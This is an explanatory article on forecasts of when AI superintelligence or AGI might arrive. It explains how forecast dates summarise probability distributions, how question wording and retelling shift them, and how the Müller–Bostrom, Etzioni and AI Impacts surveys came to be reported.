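# Forecasts of when artificial superintelligence will arrive, and how the dates are put to the public

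## What a forecast date for superintelligence states

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would be much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people in every intellectual activity and so be the last invention they needed to make. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) retells his argument. Researchers, professional forecasters and heads of AI companies have since predicted arrival dates for ASI, or for an earlier stage of AI that the public tends to mistake for it. Some dates come from surveys, others from computer models, and many from one person's judgement.

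Forecasts of superintelligence often reach readers outside the field as a single year. That year summarizes a set of probabilities for when an event will happen, and forecasters define the event in different ways. Comparing two forecasters' dates is therefore not enough to tell whether they agree about the future of AI.

### The events that forecasters date

The definition of superintelligence given above comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress built by a group of forecasters. As a rough measure, they say the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans has to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind require much more in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They say a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten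 years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do the work perhaps ten times faster. A system could meet the AI Futures Project's definition years before it met DeepMind's, so a forecaster asked about both would have to give two dates.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the milestone most often substituted for superintelligence in public discussion. It roughly means AI as capable as humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary widely. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that about matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, whereas *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* requires a system that can do any cognitive task a human can. Some humans can prove a research theorem or design a chip, but the median human cannot, so a good deal of progress may lie between the two levels. The same paper criticizes writers for often using AGI and superintelligence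 interchangeably.

Some authors have stopped using the term "AGI". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in the first post of her Substack that she preferred "human-level AI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways; a phrase that sounds vague at least prompts readers to ask what it means. The AI Futures Project instead replaced "AGI" with narrower milestones, including a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top experts at virtually everything.

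An intelligence explosion is a process, while AGI and superintelligence are kinds of system. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mechanism is a loop in which AI systems that can do AI research serve as extra research staff and build better AI systems. Those systems amount to a larger and faster staff, so they build the next generation sooner.

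Several things slow the loop down. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever its designer. Chan and colleagues express the contest between growing research labour and growing difficulty as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the AI research:

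- if *r* is greater than 1, the growth in labour wins and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at a constant rate;
- if *r* is less than 1, progress fades.

They cite central estimates of *r* from three subfields of AI, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. They describe the uncertainty as substantial and the data as limited.

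This matters for dates because an explosion could begin without soon producing a superintelligence. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence arrives a few months after a superhuman AI researcher; in others, the explosion stops and superintelligence arrives only once there is more computing power. Superintelligence also doesn't require an explosion. Self-improvement is one of four routes to it from AGI that Genewein and colleagues discuss; the others are larger models, a new kind of algorithm, and large groups of AI systems that achieve together what none could alone. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it does so in general. Readers could easily mistake a forecast of such narrow ability for a forecast of superintelligence.

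Forecasts can also date events other than new AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI forecasts in the newsletter thezvi, asked "Time Until What?" and listed what people may mean by their "timelines": the year a particular system exists, the year AI runs AI research with humans out of the loop, the year AI visibly changes the physical world, the point after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome, or the point at which everyone is dead. A forecaster may well expect these events to be years apart.

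### A forecast is a spread over years

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve had the form 1/(*t*\* − *t*), which grows without limit as the time *t* approaches *t*\*, and they calculated that *t*\* was Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population did not grow without limit. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which discusses this forecast, instead treats the timing of an intelligence explosion as random, with a range of possible dates, some more likely than others.

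Most careful AI forecasts divide 100% of the probability among the years when the event might happen and the possibility that it never does, even if the published version doesn't show this. The numbers below are invented, but their shape is common in this field, with a lot of probability in the near future and a long tail after it.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Total so far | Total so far, given arrival by 2100 |
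|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% | 19% |
| 2028 | 12% | 27% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 37% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% | 56% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% | 64% |
| 2032–2100 | 29% | 80% | 100% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | 100% | – |

The *mode*, or modal year, is the single most probable year, here 2027. The tail holds 29% of the probability, but this is spread over 69 years, so each of those years has little. The *median* is the year by which the total probability reaches 50%, here 2031.

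A *conditional forecast* holds only if something else is true. Suppose someone asks when the event will happen, assuming it happens by 2100. The last row then drops out, leaving 80 points. The running total passes half of that, 40, during 2030, so the conditional median is 2030. This is a year earlier than the unconditional median, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The shift would be larger if the last row had a larger share.

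So the forecaster can give three dates without changing any beliefs. A newspaper could report that the most likely year is 2027, that the event has an even chance of happening by 2031, or that it will probably happen by 2030 if it happens this century. Each report would be accurate, and the newspaper could fairly call any of the three years "the forecast". But a reader who saw only the 2027 date might not realize that the forecaster sees an 85% chance that the event won't happen that year.

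The gap between mode and median mattered in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had explained at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but that they kept the date because 2027 was still his mode and changing the story would have been annoying.

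Forecasters who want to show more of the spread quote *quantiles*, the years by which the probability reaches a chosen level, usually 10% and 90%. In the invented table the 10% year is 2027, since that year alone has 15%. There is no 90% year before 2100, because the total has reached only 80% by then, and there may be none at all if most of the last row stands for "never". "Never" is a bigger problem for the average, which can't be calculated if "never" is one of the entries.

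In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The median is five years after the first date and more than fifty years before the last. A person who heard only "2032" would probably picture a much narrower range. In the same post, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. With uncertainty this large, Genewein and colleagues doubt that a mean or median helps decision-makers much, and recommend using a range of forecasts that forecasters revise often.

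A model also yields a date when every input is set to its median value, and this date can be mistaken for "the forecast". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes it from the modal year and the median arrival date. The date from median inputs sometimes differs significantly from the median of thousands of simulated runs because the inputs interact. Forecasters then adjust the model's output for whatever they think it leaves out, so their own median can differ from both.

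### How the question shapes the date

Nobody can observe a forecaster's distribution directly, but there are two common ways to ask for it. A fixed-year question gives a date and asks for a probability ("How likely is it by 2030?"). A fixed-probability question gives a probability and asks for a date ("By what year is it 50% likely?"). Someone who really had the invented table in mind would answer 45% and 2031, whichever question came first, because both answers come from the same column.

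Most people have no such table in mind. They form an answer when asked, and the question's wording can affect it. Psychologists call it *framing* when different wordings of the same question or fact change people's judgements. The AI Futures Project cites "huge framing effects" between the two question types in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and takes them as a sign that most experts have not thought much about when AGI will come. That seems plausible, though it is hard to tell whether a respondent has thought too little about AI or is unused to expressing beliefs as probabilities. In either case, the date a survey reports depends partly on the wording of its questions.

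Framing also affects audiences. A 45% chance of superintelligence by 2030 is the same forecast as a 55% chance that it won't arrive by then, but the two wordings may affect a reader's mood differently.

There are two ways to forecast a date for superintelligence. One is to ask for the date directly. The other is to ask when human-level AI will arrive and how long the step from there to superintelligence will take, then add the two. The second method requires forecasters to estimate the length of that step, which the direct question leaves implicit. However, adding the median arrival date for human-level AI to the median length of the step does not generally give the median arrival date for superintelligence.

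For example, suppose the invented table gives dates for AGI, and the forecaster thinks superintelligence will follow after two years with 60% probability and after thirty years with 40%. The median gap is two years, and adding it to the median for AGI, 2031, gives 2033. But superintelligence will arrive by 2033 only if AGI arrives by 2031, which has a 51% chance, and the gap is two years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.51 × 0.60, or about 31%, well below the 50% expected of a median date.

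To add the gap between AGI and superintelligence to the date of AGI correctly, a forecaster needs the full distribution for each and some view of how they are related. In the AI Futures Project's model, an early AGI tends to go with a short gap. Kokotajlo was not sure that this was right, because if AGI came late, vast amounts of computing power would already be available and the final step might be extremely fast.

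### What changes when someone passes the date on

People who retell a forecast choose which milestone, statistic, condition and unit to report, and often which comparison to make. These choices can change what the audience hears even when they are honest.

A headline can name a different milestone from the one forecast in the text. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in the title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 after all, but their forecast was that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They have reasons to connect the two, but the argument for that connection is separate from the date. Survey summaries also involve a choice of milestone. A reader of *When do experts think human-level AI will be created* objected that the post gave the date for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI)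 and left out a much later date, from the same survey, for "full automation of labor" (FAOL).

The November forecast was also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Such conditions are easily lost because they tend to appear in brackets or footnotes, while the year appears in the title. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo's own one-sentence version, that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", which omits the condition and gives no probability. The magazine added, though, that even within the AI safety community most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

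People who retell a forecast often leave out which statistic the date represents. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers-advice organisation's review of forecasts, compares groups of experts by the year in which each reaches a 25% chance, and labels the column accordingly. That is a reasonable choice for readers who want to know how soon to prepare, but it gives earlier dates than medians would. In the invented table, the 25% year is 2028. Company statements can be much harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to consider what probability the AI company Anthropic attached to its prediction, because only some of the wording, such as "we expect", sounded like more than 50%.

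In 2026, "2040" and "fourteen years away" are the same claim, but the second becomes outdated as time passes. A forecaster who sticks to 2040 will say "ten years away" in 2030, so a chart of years remaining would show a steady fall even though the forecaster had learned nothing new and still expected the same date. Similarly, "within five years" in an old article will mislead anyone who does not check when it was published.

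A comparison ties the year to something in the reader's life. 80,000 Hours reports that many skeptics now accept that AGI might arrive within two decades, and adds that today's college students will turn 40 around then. The post that drew the objection about milestones claimed that human-level AI would probably come within its readers' lifetimes. The objector replied that this held for the milestone the post kept but, for most readers, not for the one it left out. Such comparisons make a distant year easier to picture, but they depend on the reader's age, since 2050 falls before a student's retirement but well after their grandmother's.

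## The 2012–2013 survey that dated superintelligence in two steps

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people with an interest in AI. They asked when machines would reach a certain level of ability, and then how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years and within thirty. They did not ask for a date for superintelligence, though a popular essay later attributed one to the respondents.

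### The questions and the people who answered

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term because respondents might associate "AGI" or "singularity" with a particular camp. They later thought they should have said whether "most" referred to the number of professions or of people working in them. The research group AI Impacts uses the same name for a much more demanding milestone in a later series of surveys.

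In the first forecasting question, respondents had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and give the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". In the next question, they had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years. This standard is weaker than the usual definition of superintelligence, because a machine could meet it and still be worse than people at a large minority of jobs.

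Müller and Bostrom invited four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them sceptical of claims of easy progress;
- AGI: people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012;
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

The table gives the median answers.

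| Group | Invited | Responses | HLMI 10% likely | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
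| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

People usually quote the bottom row, which depends heavily on the AGI group because it supplied 42% of the responses. That group's median for HLMI was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The AGI group was also far more confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but the most-cited authors gave that a median chance of only 50%.

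The medians also leave out the "never" responses, of which there were seven for the 50% year and 28 for the 90% year. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median for the 90% year falls about 60% of the way through the dated answers, ordered from earliest to latest, so it is probably later than 2075. The mean 50% year was 2081, later than the median, because a few people chose dates centuries away and nobody could choose a date in the past to balance them.

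Critics focused on the sample. Scott Alexander complained in 2017 on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that it had too many people from "weird futurist conferences". Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, argued that people who choose to work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it early. He asked 200 authors from two leading AI conferences the HLMI question, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2061. The median was 2065 for 101 robotics experts and 2039 for readers of a news website, so Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered more like Walsh's lay readers than like his experts.

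The AGI group can't account for the whole difference, though, because the TOP100 authors gave 2050, which is still eleven years earlier than the date Walsh's AI researchers gave. His respondents had also just judged, one by one, whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation, which may have made them think harder about jobs that are difficult to automate.

Some people also refused to answer, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. These gave no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions and that the results were not well-founded predictions.

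### Combining the two steps

Suppose one person held all the median beliefs in the bottom row. HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and superintelligence has a 75% chance of following within thirty years. If the length of the second step does not depend on the date of the first, the chance of both is

0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375, or 37.5%.

In every such case superintelligence exists by 2070, so its chance of arriving by 2070 is at least 37.5%. The figure is a lower bound because the multiplication leaves out other routes. For example, superintelligence could arrive in 2065, either 15 years after HLMI arrives in 2050 or 35 years after HLMI arrives in 2030.

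Calculating how much these routes add requires the whole distribution for each step, but the survey gives only three points for the first and two for the second. A crude fix is to draw straight lines between the points. This spreads the 40% probability that HLMI arrives between 2040 and 2075 evenly over those years, and the chance that superintelligence has followed rises steadily from 10% after two years to 75% after thirty. On these assumptions, cases in which HLMI arrives after 2040 add about 14 percentage points, which brings the chance of superintelligence by 2070 to about 51% and puts the median year at about 2069. Other curves would move the median by some years.

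As in the invented example earlier, adding the medians gives the wrong date. On the same straight lines, the median gap is about 19 years, which added to 2040 gives 2059. But the chance of superintelligence by 2059 is about 40%, so the sum is ten years too early. Both steps have long tails on the late side. An HLMI arrival fifty years after the median date can't be offset by one fifty years before it, because that date would lie in the past.

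Treating the medians as one person's beliefs is questionable, because the people who gave the middle answer to the first question may not be those who gave it to the second. Also, the group with the earliest dates for HLMI gave the highest chance of a quick second step. Multiplying each group's own medians gives a chance of at least 45% by 2070 for the AGI group, but at least 25% by 2080 for the TOP100 group. Combining each respondent's answers before taking the median would be better, and anyone could try this because Müller and Bostrom put the raw data online. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) points out that their own analysis stopped at descriptive statistics.

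The gap between two forecast dates can depend a good deal on whether it is calculated from the group's medians or from each person's answers. In *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a poll among effective altruists, respondents dated AGI and, separately, the point at which things would get "crazy". The two medians were about one year apart, but the gap was about three years when the poll's author matched each person's two answers.

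### How the survey became "2060"

In January 2015 Tim Urban published a two-part essay on superintelligence on his blog, Wait But Why. He correctly reported the survey's three median years for HLMI. He noted that respondents gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty, but that the survey did not give the gap they would have thought 50% likely. "For ballpark purposes" he guessed twenty years, added that to 2040 and got 2060.

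Urban's guess about the gap was reasonable, since the straight lines above give almost the same number. His mistake was to add it to 2040 and present the sum as the experts' median. He warned that the statistics were speculative, and a reader who followed the calculation could see which part was his. Much later in the essay, however, he wrote that "the median expert put that moment at 2060" and set this beside the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2045. Kurzweil had given that year himself, whereas no survey respondent could have given 2060, because the questionnaire had no space for a date of superintelligence.

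Wait But Why also changed the milestone. A footnote expands HLMI as "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" and equates it with AGI, which Urban defines as AI at least as capable as a human "across the board". Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level", and their respondents had dated something weaker. Urban also told teenage readers that over half of the experts were almost certain AGI would arrive within those readers' lifetimes. He relied on the 90% year, 2075, but that median leaves out the 28 "never" responses. It guarantees only that at least 71 of the 170 responses, or 42%, gave 2075 or earlier.

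Urban's essay became an introduction to the subject for people outside the field. Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, recommended it on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, as "a perfect primer for the layperson". On the Straight Dope message board, the thread *Human extinction or immortality in the next 40 years?* opens with a summary in which superintelligence "will be achieved" within 20 to 40 years. The writer admitted to probably oversimplifying, but the summary left out the probabilities and gave a shorter wait than the 45 years in Urban's essay.

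### Etzioni's poll and two possible headlines

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that Bostrom's surveys reflected the field, and in 2016 he asked about superintelligence directly. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his anonymous poll to 193 of its Fellows, a title for researchers with long records of significant work. Eighty replied. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. The Fellows appear to have chosen from four options:

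| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He argued that 92.5% of the Fellows had put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out, and that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But 75% expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Both majorities include the 54 Fellows who put it more than 25 years away. Their option covered every date from 2041 onward, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 gave the same answer as one who expected it in 2500.

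The question also didn't specify a probability. A Fellow who thought superintelligence 30% likely by 2041 had to decide whether "when do you think" meant the most likely year, the median or a date by which it was nearly certain. Walsh found that the poll roughly agreed with Müller and Bostrom's survey if the question was read as asking for the year by which superintelligence was 90% likely, but thought the question too ambiguous and the options too coarse to support much of a conclusion.

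Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 54 who had answered "more than 25 years", but he considered superintelligence a serious risk, so his answer did not support the headline. He and Dafoe suggested that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

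They also argued that the two sets of results were consistent. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that even HLMI would not reach a 50% chance of arriving until more than 25 years later, so most people with such views would have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. The straight-line calculation supports their argument, since it gives superintelligence only about an 18% chance of arriving by 2041. Bostrom thought that the medians in the expert surveys put too little probability on late dates.

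They also objected to the word "threat", because Etzioni had asked only about timing. The earlier survey had asked about consequences, and more than half of its TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years off. Dafoe was not neutral, since he was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, as FHI's notice of the reply mentions, but readers can check the point about the answer options themselves. Etzioni responded in November 2016. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, defended the use of data in judging AI risk, and left the remaining disagreements to be settled over time.

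### A 2026 estimate of the gap

In June 2026 Scott Alexander published his own figures for both steps in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, on the assumption that no catastrophe or international pause intervenes. His AGI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. For the second step he defines two end points and estimates a gap for each:

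| End point | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| AI that, given labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Alexander calls only the second of these "Bostromian superintelligence". The first is closer to what Müller and Bostrom asked about, though under it a different AI may lead in each field. Their respondents gave a 75% chance of the transition happening within thirty years. Alexander gives the same chance of reaching the first end point within ten years and the second within fifty, so he expects a faster transition than they did by the first definition and a slower one by the second.

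His case for a short gap is that AI needed only a few years to go from beating professionals at chess and Go to beating everyone, and that AI may speed up its own improvement. But he also notes that people have usually had to experiment widely with one level of technology before reaching the next. If new tools take more than a year to spread, no level of intelligence could produce a century of progress in a year.

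Adding Alexander's median date for AGI and his median time from AGI to Bostromian superintelligence gives 2044. If the two steps are independent, multiplying their 50% chances guarantees only a 25% chance of superintelligence by then. His most likely scenario is earlier, with AGI in 2031 and Bostromian superintelligence in the late 2030s.

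## The AI Impacts surveys and the gap of decades between two wordings

Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, which made them an unusual group. AI Impacts instead invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their subject. In each of the four rounds of its survey since 2016, it has asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. The answers to these nearly identical questions are more than half a century apart. In the 2023 round, the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Writers who cite the survey usually give only 2047.

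### The four rounds

The table shows who answered and the year by which their pooled forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance.

| Round | Authors invited from | Responses | Response rate | HLMI (tasks) | FAOL (occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 6 venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
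| December 2024 | 6 venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two conferences are NeurIPS and ICML, which publish much of the research in machine learning. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal. The new venues do not seem to explain why respondents gave earlier dates that year. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample. The questions also barely changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

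AI Impacts paid respondents and revealed little about the subject before they agreed to take part, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about the future of AI. Only 7.6% of those who answered in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to respond than others, and found no bias large enough to change the results much. But they couldn't rule out such a bias, because 85% of the invited researchers didn't respond.

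AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, more than a year after Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, said the results should be out soon. She was replying in July 2025 to a forum post asking for recent surveys, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

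Staff at the companies that build the most advanced models are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. If their researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's date is later than it would be if the sample included them in proportion. The answers also date from December 2024, so they don't reflect later developments in AI.

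Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. The difference is probably rounding, because the pooled forecast was 37 years from a survey that ran from June to August, which falls close to the boundary between the two years. Portfolio also says that the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those 27 years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in the forecast.

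Most of that change happened between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL 48 years earlier. Over the same period, respondents' dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Respondents already expected many of these tasks within ten years, so those dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents probably don't reach a date for HLMI by working through what AI still can't do.

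### What the two questions ask

AI Impacts tells respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". For FAOL, it first defines an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", then defines full automation of labour as the point when all occupations are fully automatable. In both cases it asks respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a job can count as automatable while people still do it.

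Both milestones are much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI. But neither is superintelligence, because a machine could be slightly better than human workers at everything without being *much* better than the best of them.

On a literal reading, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI even covers tasks that nobody does for a living. The wording of FAOL is also slightly looser, since its last sentence requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues say that achieving HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already happened or is close, but respondents put FAOL 56 to 104 years after HLMI.

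### From three answers to a single date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Half are asked in how many years the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half are asked how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or within 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then average the curves by taking the mean probability for each year. The reported date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

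That year can be far from anyone's own answer. Suppose one person thinks HLMI is 50% likely within 10 years and 90% likely within 20, while another thinks it is 10% likely within 30 years and 50% likely within 100. Their average probability for HLMI within 20 years is below 50%, because the first person gives 90% and the second gives less than 10%. Their average for 30 years is above 50%, because the first gives more than 90% and the second gives 10%. The pooled date therefore falls between 20 and 30 years from now, although their own 50% dates are 10 and 100 years away.

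Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for when FAOL would be 50% likely was about 784,000 years away, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published on its website.

Adamczewski also tested the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so in general it can't match all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance by then. Most fits were acceptable, however, and the pooled forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched all three answers.

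The median raw answers from 2023, which involve no curves at all, already contain both of the large effects in this survey.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

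People give later forecasts when asked about fixed years than when asked about fixed probabilities. The median respondent given fixed probabilities thought HLMI would be 50% likely in 20 years, while the median respondent given fixed years thought it would take 40 years to become that likely. The pooled curves also differ by a factor of two, at 17 years for fixed probabilities and 34 for fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both versions. AI Impacts assigned people to the versions at random, so the type of question must account for nearly all of the difference.

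Grace and colleagues don't say why the wording has this effect. One possible reason is that fixed years let people rule out early arrival. Someone who thinks HLMI has no chance of arriving within ten years can answer 0%. With fixed probabilities, everyone has to name a year by which HLMI is 10% likely, and people may choose a near one. The wording also affected forecasts of when retail sales jobs will be automated. The median answer with fixed years was a 50% chance by 2043, but 85% of the people given fixed probabilities put the 50% chance at that year or earlier.

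This makes the 2023 shift more convincing. Even the fixed-years version alone gave 34 years, less than the 37 years the two versions combined gave in 2022.

### Why FAOL comes so much later

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap", and Portfolio reports that its cause is still unclear after the fourth round. The published answers allow at least a rough test of some explanations.

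The pooling method can't be the cause of the gap, since the gap also appears in the raw medians. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability, they put an even chance of FAOL 50 years later than an even chance of HLMI. When they were asked for the probability by a fixed year, they gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance.

Only the respondents who dated HLMI had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A war or a ban on AI research would delay both milestones, but only the FAOL forecasts should allow for it. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap. The mean chance within 20 years was about 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. If the milestones were really the same and a disruption would prevent both, explaining the whole gap this way would require the chance of avoiding a disruption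 to be 12/35, or about a third. Using the median answers, 30% and 2%, it would be 7%. Few AI researchers can think it that likely that something will bring science to a halt by 2043.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked people when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to date that too. They had therefore just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate when they were asked to date the automation of *every* job. The HLMI question did not follow a similar set of questions. The same effect may partly explain why Walsh's AI researchers, who had first judged a list of occupations, gave a late date. Asking a random half of respondents about FAOL without the earlier questions about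 jobs would show how much the order matters.

Respondents may also understand "task" and "occupation" differently from AI Impacts. An AI researcher might think of a task as something short with a clear measure of success, like the tests researchers use to compare models, and of an occupation as years of varied work that involves judgement, physical skill and responsibility for mistakes.

Two results fit this idea. First, AI Impacts asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projected that rate forwards. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the pooled forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, which suggests that people who date HLMI may be thinking of progress in research like their own. Second, Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 many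 respondents put the probability of FAOL close to zero and many others put it close to 100%, with no such split for HLMI. Some people may treat FAOL as roughly the same event as HLMI, while others think that at least one occupation will not be automated for centuries.

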